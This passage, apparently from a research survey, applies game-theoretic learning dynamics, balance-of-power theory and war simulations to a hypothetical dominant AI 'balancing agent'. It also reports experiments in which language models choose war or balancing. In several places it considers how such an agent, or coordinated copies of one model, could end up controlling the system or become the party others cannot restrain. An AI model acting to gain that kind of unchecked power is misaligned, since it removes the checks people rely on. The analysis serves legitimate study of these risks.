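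Under fictitious play, the players' average behaviour does not swing forever, but it can settle extremely slowly. Daskalakis and Pan studied a zero-sum game with *n* strategies per player in which one player gains only when the choices match. With some tie-breaking rules, the error shrinks only in proportion to *t* to the power −1/*n*, where *t* is the number of rounds. With ten strategies, reducing the error to a tenth could take ten billion times as many rounds.

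How quickly players adjust also affects whether they settle. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) analyses a family of learning rules in games with two players and two strategies each. If the best replies form a loop and the players respond quickly, play commonly ends in a cycle or in chaos. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs settle near an even random mix of their strategies, which may be far from the equilibrium. Responsiveness has much the same effect as gain in feedback theory. Loops of best replies are less common when the players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together.

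### What a fixed rule leaves for the others

None of these theorems concerns a dominant balancing agent, so the following is an inference from them. An agent with a fixed rule does not learn, so it is part of the environment for the other agents, and its rule shapes the game they play with one another.

If only one other party learns and the rule depends on a limited number of recent moves, the learner has an ordinary one-agent problem with a finite set of situations and fixed consequences, which Q-learning can solve. But the best policy may be a cycle. Suppose a party earns 3 in each round when it is strong and nothing when it is weak, and the agent sends aid in the round after any weakness. The aid is worth 4 to a party that is strong when it arrives and 1 to one that is still weak. Staying strong earns 3 a round and staying weak earns 1. Alternating earns 0 and then 7, an average of 3.5,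 so the party keeps alternating forever even after its learning has converged.

With two or more learners, the details of the rule matter more. Suppose the agent pools all payoffs and divides them equally. Any change that helps one party then helps all of them, which makes this a common-interest game. If the parties change strategy one at a time, and only when they gain, the total rises with every change. A finite game has a finite number of strategy combinations, so the changes must eventually stop.

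Pooling all payoffs ends the cycle in Shapley's game immediately. The total payoff is 1 in all six pairs of the cycle, so each player always gets one half and has no reason to move. Pooling any smaller share does not end the cycle. If the agent pools 90 percent of payoffs and leaves the rest with whoever earned them, Row gets 0.55 when the numbers match, 0.45 when Column's number is one below Row's, and 0 otherwise. Column gets 0.45, 0.55 and 0 in the same cases. At any share below 100 percent, the players still rank the outcomes as Shapley's proof requires.

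But 90 percent pooling does slow the cycle. By Shapley's formula, each run is now at least 5.5 times as long as the one before, and the fifth lasts at least 915 rounds, long enough that an observer could easily conclude the rule had worked.

Complete pooling is difficult because a party usually bears some burdens alone, such as the effort of contributing, and can free ride on the others. A common-interest game can also settle on a worse outcome than the best available. If two parties each get 10 when both choose a new standard, 5 when both keep the old one and nothing when they differ, neither will abandon the old standard by itself. If they start on different standards and both adjust at the same moment, they can keep swapping without ever matching. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* showed that rules like fictitious play can fail even in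 some coordination games. Players who eventually forget old moves and make small random errors do coordinate in the long run.

A prize for whoever is behind creates a very different game. Suppose two parties each choose a strength of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each unit is worth 1 to its owner. The agent pays a prize of 4 to the weaker party, or 2 to each if they tie. The best replies are:

| Other party's strength | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
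|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each party undercuts the other until one of them reaches zero. The other then does best by giving up the prize and returning to full strength. The undercutting starts again, so no pair of fixed strengths satisfies both parties.

The prize is effectively zero-sum, since its total is fixed and one party's gain is the other's loss. The rest of each party's benefit depends only on its own choice, so the whole game in this example is equivalent to a zero-sum game and the results on orbits apply directly. If the parties also affect each other in other ways, such as through trade, those results apply only to the extent that the prize outweighs these effects.

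A zero-sum game does not have to cycle, though. If the prize is below 2, neither party gains by undercutting the other, and both stay at full strength. If it is above 6, both drop to zero and stay there. The parties cycle when the prize is in between. An agent powerful enough to raise the prize above 6 could therefore end the cycle, but it would leave both parties equally weak.

### When cycles do no harm

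In matching pennies, each player's average over a full orbit is exactly the equilibrium value of one half. If only long-run totals matter, the orbit does no harm. For example, a user of shared computing time may not care about getting too much one hour and too little the next. But a good average doesn't protect a bloc that its rival can conquer during a single large swing. Milionis and colleagues review work showing that averages can converge while play itself diverges, repeats or is chaotic, so a good average is no evidence that the swings are small.

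Averages can also converge to a bad result. In the prize example, each party's average strength in equilibrium is between 1 and 2, compared with 3 when there is no prize. The agent pays out 4 per round, and the parties' combined strength falls from 6 to between 2 and 4.

In games that are not zero-sum, the guarantee about averages is weaker. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it does at least as well as its best single strategy would have done. According to Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, the average play of such learners converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that this condition does not rule out strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than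 some alternative whatever the others do.

Players can even do better in a cycle than at equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studies three players in a ring who each choose heads or tails. A player who matches the previous player gets 0, one who plays heads against tails gets 1, and one who plays tails against heads gets a larger amount *M*. In the only Nash equilibrium, the three together get 3*M*/(*M* + 1), which is less than 3. If *M* is at least 7 and the players do not all start with the same mix, the replicator equation leads to a loop of six combinations in which the total is *M* + 1. With *M* = 10, the total is 11 in the loop and about 2.7 at equilibrium.

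Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) give conditions under which a wider class of learning rules earns an average total payoff at least as high as a Nash equilibrium. But Ligett and Piliouras, in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, note that in the worst case, no-regret learners do no better than the worst Nash equilibrium. They also describe price competition in which such learners make a profit, presumably at their customers' expense, although sellers in equilibrium would make none.

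A high total payoff can also be shared very unequally. In the ring game with *M* = 10, at each point of the loop one player gets 10, another gets 1 and the third gets nothing. The players take turns in these positions, but play stays near each point for longer and longer. In Shapley's game, the players together get 1 per round in the cycle, compared with two thirds in equilibrium, yet by the end of the second lap Row goes 214 rounds without getting anything. A party with limited reserves might not survive that long, in which case the cycle would have led to collapse.

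Kleinberg and colleagues mention another way to reach the high total in the ring game. Somebody picks one player at random to play heads and has the other two play tails. No player gains by disobeying, and with *M* = 10 each gets about 3.7 per round on average, compared with 0.9 in the Nash equilibrium. Drawing again every round would keep long losing streaks rare. A powerful agent could make this draw without measuring any gap or moving any resources, as long as the others believed the draw was fair.

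## Balance-of-power theory: which party can hold the balance

In the learning models, each party chooses alone. States can also combine, and balance-of-power theory is mostly about who sides with whom. Its classical claim is that states combine against any state that threatens to dominate them. Kenneth Waltz gave this claim its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argues that balances of power tend to form, even if every state is trying to dominate the rest, because states have no government above them and want most of all to survive (summarized in Özgüler, *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, 2013).

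If Waltz is right, a balance is a by-product of states looking after themselves and needs no balancing rule. In an older idea, one party, the "holder of the balance", stands outside two rival coalitions and joins whichever is weaker. A 1579 dedication to Elizabeth I of England, in a translated history of Italy, contains the claim that God had put the balance of power into her hand. The agent of weight 10 that kept switching between two blocs was a holder of the balance in this sense, though it did the job badly. Some parties, most often the strongest, are not in a position to do it at all.

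### Kaplan's rules

Morton Kaplan tried to write down what states must do to keep a balance going. His *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) gives six rules for the "essential" actors, roughly the great powers:

1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight.
2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase your capabilities.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor.
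4. Oppose any state or coalition that is becoming predominant.
5. Restrain actors that want to organize the system under a higher authority.
6. Let defeated essential actors return as acceptable partners, or promote a lesser state to replace them.

Only rule 4 is a balancing rule. Rules 1 and 2 push every state to grow, while rules 3 and 6 limit what the winners may do to the losers. An AI agent that had only rule 4 would lack those limits. Suppose it has 160 units of strength and backs a state with 60 against one with 80. Together they have 220 against 80. Unless the agent also has an instruction to stop, its ally can absorb the other state, and the system loses a member.

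*Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (Kaplan, 1961) describes a system of at least five essential actors whose stability depends on shifting, short-term alliances. Kaplan openly acknowledges that he has proved little. His model predicts what kind of alliance will form but not which actors will join it. It also predicts that if something outside the system persistently interferes with these shifts, other features will change, such as the number of essential actors. A powerful agent permanently committed to one side might interfere in this way.

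Kaplan had no game model from which to derive these results. He thought it possible that no stable set of best strategies existed, or that a player could sometimes seize dominance by breaking the pattern at a lucky moment. In the second case, the system would keep working only as long as nobody recognized such a moment. Kaplan was writing about human statesmen, but the possibility is more worrying if a newcomer can calculate much better than the incumbents. He also pointed out that a system with a handful of major actors does not average out individual decisions as a large market does, so a single decision can be decisive.

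### Two meanings of stability

Later theorists built the game models that Kaplan lacked, and they needed a sharper definition of success. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) distinguish system stability, in which no state faces the possibility of losing its sovereignty, from resource stability. Resource stability is stricter because it also requires that the division of wealth and power change only when some economies do better than others. If a state gives up a third of its resources under threat but survives, the system can have system stability but not resource stability.

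Research on the balance of power often uses the weaker definition. For example, *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle 1998) counts a system as stable if all participants survive, and tests predictions about stability in a seven-player simulation. Survival is a low bar for an AI agent that is supposed to protect the weak, since a party can survive with almost nothing.

### Threats, counterthreats and transfers

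In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), Niou and Ordeshook ask whether self-interest alone can keep every state sovereign when nobody enforces agreements. They conclude that it can in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one". Their article *Alliances in Anarchic International Systems* (1994) uses the same approach to study alliances, including which states can act as balancers.

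Each state in the model wants to maximize its holdings of a single resource, which also determines its strength in war. A coalition with more than half of the total can defeat everyone else, so it can threaten a state outside it. The target can respond with a counterthreat, proposing a different winning coalition that includes itself, or with a transfer, giving resources to one of the states threatening it so that the coalition no longer has a reason to attack.

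The other states cannot defeat a state that has exactly half of the total, because together they have only the other half. That state cannot defeat all the others either, and no one has reason to help it attack, because any further gain would give it a majority and its partner could be the next victim. Half is therefore the most that a state can hope to get from a threat, and a target can protect itself by giving one of its attackers enough to reach half.

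Suppose there are three states, A with 120 units, B with 100 and C with 80. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. If A and C threaten B, they have 200 between them. B can make itself safe by giving 30 units to A or 70 to C, and it chooses A because it gives up less. A then has 150, B has 70 and C has 80. A has gained as much as it could have hoped for, and there was no war.

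A is no safer than B, even though it is the strongest state. If B and C threaten A, the smallest transfer that lets it escape is 50 units to B, which leaves A with 70 as well.

C is safe, even though it looks like the easiest target. If A and B threaten it, C could give A 30 units and keep 50. But B would get nothing from that payment, so C can do better by inviting B to turn against A. A would then have to raise B to 150, a gain of 50 for B, and C would keep its 80 units. B cannot escape a threat from A and C in the same way. A already expects to reach 150, and C ends with 80 whichever side it takes, so neither would gain by switching.

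C gains nothing by joining a threat against A or B, yet neither threat can succeed without it. The prediction that A or B will have to give something up therefore assumes that C will join for no reward, even though it would lose nothing by refusing.

### Why neither of the two largest states can be a balancer

Niou and Ordeshook treat a balancer as a state, or a group of states, that can prevent such threats by refusing to take part in them. They find that neither of the two largest states can do this alone. The example shows why:

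| State that stays out | Strongest coalition against A | Strongest coalition against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C, 180: can threaten | C, 80: blocked |
| B | C, 80: blocked | A and C, 200: can threaten |
| C | B, 100: blocked | A, 120: blocked |

A and B can each protect the other by staying out of a threat against it, but neither can protect itself this way, because a threat against a state never needs that state's support. This holds for any number of states. If a state has less than half of the total, the others together have more than half and can threaten it without its consent. C does not face this problem because only the two largest states are in danger of having to give up part of their share, and C is not one of them.

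C has to be selective about which coalitions it refuses, though. If C ruled out every coalition, including those formed in its own defence, it could not make a counterthreat when A and B threatened it. It would have to give A 30 units and end with 50. A fixed rule that kept C out of alliances would therefore take away the flexibility that makes C safe.

Several small states can also hold the balance together. Niou and Ordeshook give an example with eight states that again have 300 units in total: one has 100, one has 80 and six have 20 each. A threat against the largest state needs the second largest and at least four small ones, and a threat against the second largest needs the largest and at least three small ones. If five small states stay out, the strongest coalition against either large state has 120 units, too few to win. Those five have 100 units, a third of all resources. By the same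 arithmetic, four would be enough, because the largest state and the remaining two small ones have only 140.

No small state can do this alone, since the other five could replace it. The small states have to coordinate, and if only three of them stay out, the second-largest state is in danger again. Copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily than governments do. If each copy acts for a different small party and all act alike, they could together hold the balance even if none is powerful.

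Nineteenth-century Britain is an obvious counterexample. It was among the strongest states of its time, and writers often describe it as holding the balance in Europe. Niou and Ordeshook reply that distance reduced the strength Britain could use on the Continent, so it was weaker there than its total resources suggest. Ordeshook and colleagues give geography a similar role in their book, where they find a fundamental conflict between being a "balancer" and being a "central power".

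The reply is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test. Without an independent measure of usable strength, any apparent exception can be explained away as having had less of it than it seemed. Kaplan had already warned that national capability is a fuzzy concept and that vague terms let a theory fit almost any set of facts. If the reply is right, a strong AI agent might also be a worse balancer than Britain was, because software can often act at full strength wherever it has a connection, so distance would not make it one of the smaller players.

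### What happens when a large state follows a rule

The result concerns which state is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides whether a threat can succeed. It does not describe a dominant state that automatically backs the weaker side. Every state in the model chooses its allies to gain resources, whereas a balancing agent may want nothing for itself.

The three-state example can at least show how much the outcome depends on the details. Suppose A is a balancing agent that supports the weaker of the other two but accepts payments as an ordinary state would. It backs C, which puts 200 units against B's 100. To B, this looks exactly like the threat from A and C described above, so B gives A 30 units, which leaves A with half of the total. The gap between B and C has shrunk from 20 units to 10, but C is now the stronger of the two.

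Suppose that A refuses all payments and stops applying pressure as soon as B and C are equal. B can then end the pressure by giving C 10 units, which leaves them with 90 each. In the rule's favour, the gap closes and B loses less than it would to a self-interested A. But B and C together still have 180 units, enough to threaten A, and the rule contains no instruction for that case. If A defends itself by the usual transfer, it has to give one of them 60 units, which makes them unequal again.

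An equal division among three states also leaves each of them open to threats. With 100 units each, any two states have 200 together and can threaten the third. If one state has 150 units and the others have 75 each, no such threat can arise in the model. An agent that equalized these holdings would therefore move the system from a division that is secure in the model to one that is open to threats.

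If the agent has more than half of all resources, a coalition wins if and only if it includes the agent. The other parties cannot restrain it even if they all combine, so the mechanism on which Waltz and the game theorists rely is absent. Whether they survive depends on the agent's rule and how well it works. An agent strong enough to move the whole system could easily be in this position.

### Costs, uncertainty and growth

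Niou and Ordeshook leave out the costs of war, uncertainty and economic growth, any of which could change the example. A and C can gain at most 100 units by conquering B. If they would lose more than that in the war, B could ignore the threat and give up nothing. The model also assumes that 151 units always defeat 149. If the outcome is uncertain, a state with slightly less than half the units may be almost as safe as one with exactly half, and a state with slightly more may still hesitate to attack.

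Growth is probably the most serious omission for a system with an AI agent in it. Suppose A has 150 units and B and C together have 150. If A grows by 3 percent in a year and the others grow by 2 percent, A has 154.5 and they have 153. A then has a majority and can defeat them both. If B and C see this coming, they have a reason to attack first, although with exactly half of the resources they cannot be sure of winning. The book by Ordeshook and colleagues adds growth, preventive war, war costs and geography to the theory, so the research programme as a whole does not omit them. These additions show that a division which looks permanent can last only as long as everyone grows at the same rate.

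### Wagner on three states and the timing of payments

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, uses a similar kind of model but reaches different conclusions. Kaplan wanted at least five essential actors. In Wagner's model, systems of two, three, four or five actors can all be stable in the zero-sum case, and in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. Wagner also finds that each type of system has at least one distribution of power that brings both peace and stability. The more stable of these distributions are unequal, which is another reason to be wary of an agent that divides power equally.

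Wagner finds that conflict of interest makes such a system more stable. When two states attack a third, they cannot trust each other, because neither can stop the other from taking more than its share of the victim's resources. If one attacker is about to become strong enough to defeat everyone, the other has good reason to change sides, so the victim survives.

For the same reason, binding agreements can make a system less stable. If the attackers could commit to a fair division of the spoils, they would have less reason to stop attacking. In Wagner's model, an AI agent that enforced every agreement, including those between attackers, could remove the victim's main protection. This is a risk of using AI agents to help parties make credible commitments, as people often hope to do.

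The amount the victim has left depends on how quickly an attacker can absorb resources relative to how quickly other states can redirect theirs. Wagner calls this implication somewhat artificial because it follows from the model's particular assumptions. Still, it resembles the effect of delay in feedback theory. If an AI agent helped one state absorb resources in days while its rivals needed months to respond, the rivals might change sides too late.

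Wagner also explains why the model's outcome differs from Niou and Ordeshook's. Suppose A and C attack B, and B concentrates its defence on C. If B can give A enough resources to reach half of the total, B loses less than it would by fighting. C also prefers this outcome if it wants to acquire resources peacefully. This is Niou and Ordeshook's result, but it requires C to be unable to respond before the transfer is complete. If C can make a counteroffer in time, B and C both do better by joining forces against A as soon as A tries to accept. Software can transfer money or computing power almost instantly, so Niou and Ordeshook's assumption may fit AI agents better than it fits states, which have to hand over territory or armies.

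### Do states balance at all?

All this assumes that weaker states are willing to combine when they need to. But according to Özgüler, Powell's *In the shadow of power* (1999) studies how three states align and finds no general tendency to balance.

A state might not join the weaker side. Suppose A and B are at war, with the same strengths as before, and that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. If C joins A, they have 200 of the 300 units and a two-in-three chance of winning. If C joins B, they have 180 units and a three-in-five chance. Joining A therefore gives C a better chance of victory, but it also leaves C alone afterwards with a stronger partner. C may also prefer to stand aside and let the others wear each other down. The best choice depends on the losses from war and on what C expects its partner to do after a victory, so small changes in these assumptions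 can switch a model's result from balancing to its opposite.

Some scholars argue that a preponderance of power is more stable than an even distribution. Powell (1996) lists Geoffrey Blainey, A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler among them. The usual reasoning is that a weak state will not start a war it is certain to lose, and a strong one can often get what it wants without fighting. This would favour a dominant AI agent over a balanced system, at least for preventing war. But the strength that keeps others from fighting would also let the agent take what they have, so this kind of peace depends on the agent's restraint.

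Özgüler offers a model that supports Waltz. It describes peacetime, when states divide their strength among possible opponents instead of forming coalitions against a single target. A state's security against another is the difference between what the two direct at each other. In what Özgüler calls a bilateral equilibrium, any two states direct equal amounts at each other. If states A, B and C have strengths of 120, 100 and 80, this is possible only if A and B direct 70 units at each other, A and C direct 50, and B and C direct 30. If A had 160 units, B 80 and C 60, no such division would exist, because B and C would fall 20 units short of matching A even if they directed everything they had at it.

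Özgüler finds that, without such a dominant state, cautious states that ambitiously maximize their own security end up in this equilibrium. It leaves every state only barely secure, and Özgüler describes reaching and maintaining it as difficult and risky. Doing so is harder with many strong states than with two.

The model also covers states that do not act strategically, which Özgüler calls irrational. This fairly describes an agent that applies a fixed rule whatever the others do. One irrational state among ambitious security seekers usually does little harm, and a bilateral equilibrium remains the most likely outcome. It does more harm if it is one of the two strongest states. For example, if A directs all of its 120 units at B because B is stronger than C, B cannot match it even with everything it has. Two irrational states can also upset the equilibrium if together they are strong enough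 to dominate the rest. Özgüler's states only divide their strength and never fight or bargain, so the model cannot show whether an upset equilibrium leads to an endless cycle, a new balance or collapse.

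## Computer simulations of states that follow balancing rules

Computer simulations can show what follows when a balance breaks down, which Özgüler's model can't do because its states never fight. A programmer gives each artificial state a decision rule, lets the states quarrel, form alliances and conquer one another, and counts how many are left. As Pepinsky (2005) explains in *From Agents to Outcomes*, the programmer can also remove a single rule and run the same history again, which nobody can do with real states.

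### The EARTH simulation

Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early model of this kind in 1977, and Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed it into a simulation called EARTH. In *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), Cusack and Stoll argue that the key concepts of realpolitik, the view that states mainly pursue power, are vague, and that writing a program would force people to define them.

EARTH starts with 98 states on a grid. In each round, a state can start a dispute, both sides can look for allies, and the dispute can turn into a war that the winners profit from. The states' resources then grow, and a new round begins. Each state follows one of four rules:

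| Rule | When it attacks | When it helps a target that asks |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeker | It expects to win | It expects to be on the winning side |
| Power balancer | It expects to win | Always |
| Collective security | Never | Always |
| Expected-utility maximizer | The expected gain exceeds the expected loss | The expected gain exceeds the expected loss |

An expected-utility maximizer weighs each outcome by its probability. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, would gain 20 units from victory and would lose 25 from defeat. The expected gain is 12 and the expected loss is 10, so it attacks. At a 50 percent chance, the expected gain falls to 10 and the expected loss rises to 12.5, so it does not attack.

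The power balancer departs from pure balancing because it helps whichever state is under attack, which may be the stronger side, and also attacks states it expects to beat. Those states are usually weaker than it is, so its victories widen the gaps between states.

### Balancing against collective security

In *The management of power in a warring state system*, Cusack (1989) used EARTH, a large simulation, to compare balancing, collective security and a laissez-faire policy in which each state looks after itself. Collective security tended to do better than the two realist policies at both keeping individual states alive and preserving the system. Power balancers and collective-security states in EARTH always defend a target that asks for help, and differ mainly in whether they start wars. The result may therefore reflect the harm done by attacks more than the value of helping the weak.

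Cusack and Stoll's *Collective Security and State Survival in the Interstate System* (1994) simulated systems that mixed collective-security states with expected-utility maximizers. Just over 40 percent of the 3,240 runs, which lasted up to 1,000 rounds each, ended with more than one state. The predicted chance of a system surviving was 0.398 with no collective-security states and 0.634 with 75. If the risk of collapse were the same in every round, 75 such states would cut it from about 0.09 to about 0.05 percent a round.

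A small number of collective-security states, however, slightly lowered the rate of survival in the simulations, possibly because a little help can enlarge a war without preventing it. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example has a strength of 60 and the target 40, and that a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. If a neighbour of strength 5 always helps the target, the attacker's chance falls from 60 to 57 percent. The attacker still expects to gain 0.7 units, and the helper will probably share in the defeat. A second helper of the same size lowers the chance to 54.5 percent, and the attacker no longer expects to gain.

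A single helper with a strength of 10 would also deter this attacker, so the poor results with a few ordinary defenders don't show that one very strong defender would fail.

The good results with 75 defenders are just as hard to apply to a single AI agent, because an agent that joins an existing system adds a defender and leaves all the attackers in place. Collective-security states never attack, so a system with 75 of them has only 23 possible attackers instead of 98. That alone should make conquest rarer, even if nobody helped victims. If the risk of collapse were proportional to the number of possible attackers, the predicted chance of survival would have risen to about 0.81, well above 0.634. This comparison is crude, because one successful attacker may be enough to conquer everyone, but it means the benefit could come entirely from having fewer attackers. Separating this effect from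 the effect of helping victims would require a test with states that neither attack nor help.

These experiments assign each rule to many states. None gives one state a large share of all power, makes it the only one that follows a balancing rule, and varies its share to see when the system breaks down. That would be the most direct test of a dominant balancing agent, and EARTH looks well suited to a version of it.

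Pepinsky notes that simulations of this type usually place states on a flat grid with edges and let them fight only their neighbours, although research on real wars suggests that states often fight the enemies of their allies. Few modellers have checked whether the shape of the map affects their results. The shape could matter a lot for an AI agent that can reach every party at once.

Pepinsky's more basic objection is that a simulation's data reflect the theory behind it and so can't confirm that theory. EARTH can show what its four rules lead to in an artificial world, but not that governments follow any of them. This objection has less force for an AI agent, since a developer could program it with one of these rules, but the other parties in the simulation would still be artificial.

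### One at a time or all at once

EARTH deals with conflicts one at a time. Gavan Duffy replicated the simulation in *Concurrent Interstate Conflict Simulations* (1992) to test whether this assumption matters, and the results call some of Cusack and Stoll's findings into question.

The same powers following the same balancing rule could end up with different results depending on whether they decide in turn or all at once. Suppose six equally strong powers form two alliances, four against two, and every power in the larger alliance wants to move to the smaller one. If they decide in turn, one power moves, the alliances are three against three, and no one moves again. If they all decide at once, four powers move and the smaller alliance now has all six. In the next round all six move to the other, now empty, alliance, and they keep switching together forever.

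Georgiadis (2004) studied a system much like this in *Simple Deterministic Rules in International Relations*. The system had several powers, two alliances, a fixed rule for switching alliances, and two alternative rules for how each power's strength changed. Georgiadis varied the number of powers, their initial strengths and the initial alliances, and found only two basic kinds of behaviour. Both were rather simple, but one was less stable.

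If strengths stay constant and states follow a fixed rule that depends only on the current division into alliances, the system must eventually settle on one division or cycle through several. Six powers can divide themselves between two alliances in only 64 ways, so the system must at some point return to an earlier division, and from then on it repeats itself. Changing strengths remove this guarantee because the system then has many more possible states.

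A little randomness can break the cycle. If each power in the larger alliance tosses a coin to decide whether to move, the six powers have at least a one-in-four chance of reaching three against three in any round, so they take four rounds or fewer on average. Accidental errors can have a similar effect. David Lazer, a political scientist, once watched Christopher Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life, try to act out a well-known computer simulation with 100 people standing in a 10 by 10 grid, each following a simple rule. Lazer recalls that somebody always got it wrong, the expected patterns never appeared, and Langton gave up after almost an hour. Cycles that need every party to act in perfect synchrony may be less common among governments than in simulations, though copies of one AI model could stay synchronized much more easily.

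### How defensive alliances can help a conqueror

Lazer's 2001 review of Lars-Erik Cederman's book *Emergent Actors* (1997) describes a simulation that started with a grid of 20 by 20 tiny states. Some were predators, and the rest tried only to keep what they had. In each period, every state received a random amount of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacked a neighbour if its overall advantage in resources was large enough, and conquered it if its local advantage was also large enough. Cederman ran the simulation thousands of times under different rules.

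In Cederman's simulation, defensive alliances made it more likely that one empire would take over, and so did making defence easier than attack, although balance-of-power theorists usually expect both to stabilize a system. Both slowed the predators down and stopped most of them while they were small, so when one predator did grow large, it had no rivals of similar size. An alliance of ten tiny states can hold off a predator of strength 8, but it has little chance against one of strength 40, which only another large predator could stop.

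A balancing agent that always backed the weaker side in local conflicts could make the same mistake. It would save many small parties but might also prevent the rise of middle-sized ones that could later restrain a dominant party. The dominant party in the simulation is one of the original predators, but in a system with a very strong AI agent, it could also be that agent.

Lazer finds the result compelling but has two doubts about how far it applies. First, it concerns a world of many tiny states, whereas the theories Cederman criticizes are about a handful of great powers. Lazer suggests checking whether the effect also appears in the runs that produced such a handful. Second, the model leaves out the physical and ethnic boundaries that empires run into, although Cederman did try a version in which large states extract fewer resources for their size than small ones.

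A seemingly minor detail of the program also gives large states an advantage. Each square on the grid produces a random yield, and a state's resources are the sum of its squares' yields. Random variations partly cancel out across many squares. If a single square's yield typically varies by 20 percent, the total for a state with 100 squares varies by only 2 percent. Two large predators are therefore less likely than two small ones to get a lucky opening against each other. Lazer argues that nobody can tell whether such a detail affects the main result without trying other versions, although he says Cederman tried more versions than most modellers do.

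### When nobody programs the balancing

Balancing can also appear in a simulation that has no rule for it. In *Hierarchy and war* (van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, 2025), strong states offer weaker ones protection in exchange for "tribute", such as military bases or changes in policy. The protected states get better information about their opponents, and their protector increases the losses those opponents would suffer in a war. Each state joins, leaves or switches protectors according to its own interests and the choices of all the others.

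Protection is valuable largely because it lets a state demand more in bargaining. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, have equal chances in a war, and would each lose 10 units by fighting. The state that receives a demand can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so it will accept any deal that leaves it at least 40. The other state can therefore demand 60. If the demanding state has a protector that raises its opponent's loss from fighting to 30, the opponent can expect only 20 from war, and the demand can rise to 80. In the full model, states are unsure how much their opponents would lose by fighting, so they sometimes demand too much and war breaks out.

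Van Beek and colleagues find that states with the same protector tend not to fight each other and that most wars are between states with different protectors. States that are likely to quarrel anyway tend to choose different protectors, so this pattern doesn't show that the rival blocs cause the wars. The blocs change where wars happen more than how many there are. Some states end up balancing against others, while some side with the strong. This supports Waltz's view that balancing can be a by-product of states looking after themselves.

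The protectors in this model are powerful, but they act for profit and do not follow a balancing rule. We can still use the bargaining example to see what a balancing agent would do in their place. Suppose the two states divide 100 units each year, and the agent protects whichever got less the year before, which also lets that state make the demand. The protected state gets 80 and the other gets 20. The agent then changes sides each year, so each state's share alternates between 80 and 20 forever, without any war. Weaker protection would not help much, because the state that makes the demand gets 60 even with no protection. The agent would do better to let the two states take turns making demands, or to enforce an equal split.

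Free protection would also remove a constraint that the model relies on. A state that has to pay tribute joins a protector only if the benefits exceed the tribute. If a balancing agent charges nothing, every weaker party has a reason to accept the agent's help and then ask for more from its own opponents.

### People and language models as players

Van Belle's seven-player simulation used human players, who don't have to follow any programmed rule. They played over the internet, which made it possible to collect many games fairly quickly. Van Belle tested whether the distributions of power that game theorists such as Niou and Ordeshook consider stable also keep human players in the game. Some patterns were clear when Van Belle tested one factor at a time, but testing several together gave an unexpected result. The results are better evidence about collapse than about cycles, because only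 survival counts as stability here, and a game in which seven players kept changing sides without effect would score the same as one in which they reached a lasting settlement.

Language models can now take the place of the players. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a game in which each could either attack or do nothing. The best outcome for a player was to attack alone, followed by peace, then war in which everyone attacked. The worst was to be the victim of an attack while doing nothing. The game ended after the first attack or after ten rounds, although in most versions the players did not know about the limit. Chupilkin tested four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 games per model in each version:

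| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

The higher rate of war with three players fits the old claim that systems with more great powers are less stable. However, a third player would raise the rate even if nobody behaved differently, because it adds another possible attacker. If every player attacked independently, the rate would rise from 65 to about 79 percent. But both players attacked in about half of the two-player wars, rather than the quarter expected from independent choices, perhaps because some models are much more aggressive than others. A rough calculation that allows for such differences suggests that a third player with the same habits would raise the rate to at most 76 percent. The remaining 5 points or so amount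 to about four games out of 80, which could be chance. The models' private reasoning did shift towards vulnerability and the need to strike first, so their behaviour may have changed as well.

The players in this experiment are equally strong and cannot balance, since they have no way to help a victim, join a side or choose whom to attack. The results therefore don't directly show how a balancing agent would behave, but they suggest that one might enter a system of AI players already inclined to fight early. The two-player games that ended in war had an average of only 0.02 peaceful rounds beforehand, so an agent that waits to measure a gap before it acts would nearly always have been too late in those games.

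*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models prefer balancing when they have other options. It gave seven models from 2024 a set of foreign-policy scenarios, 100 of which were about alliances. The models could recommend balancing, which meant building up a state's own strength or joining with others against a possible threat. They could also recommend siding with the rising power, leaving others to oppose it, or seeking dominance. All seven models recommended balancing most often for each of the five great powers that the study examined most closely.

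Much of this preference may come from the design, because every scenario offered two options and one was always balancing. If the three alternatives appeared equally often, a model choosing at random would recommend balancing half the time and each alternative about 17 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the figure for balancing.

Their other results raise more doubt about whether a language model would apply a balancing rule evenly. In scenarios where the choice was whether to use force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half of the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. A model with such a bias might respond to the same gap differently depending on which country was behind. All the models were also less likely to recommend a major intervention abroad when they could choose a smaller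 one. A balancing agent's gain, the size of its correction for a given gap, would then depend partly on which options it was given.

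## Reinforcement-learning simulations with fairness rules

The simulated states in EARTH followed rules that a programmer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its behaviour by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. Researchers have put several such learners into small games and given some or all of them a fairness rule. The other learners can then adapt to the rule, as real parties would.

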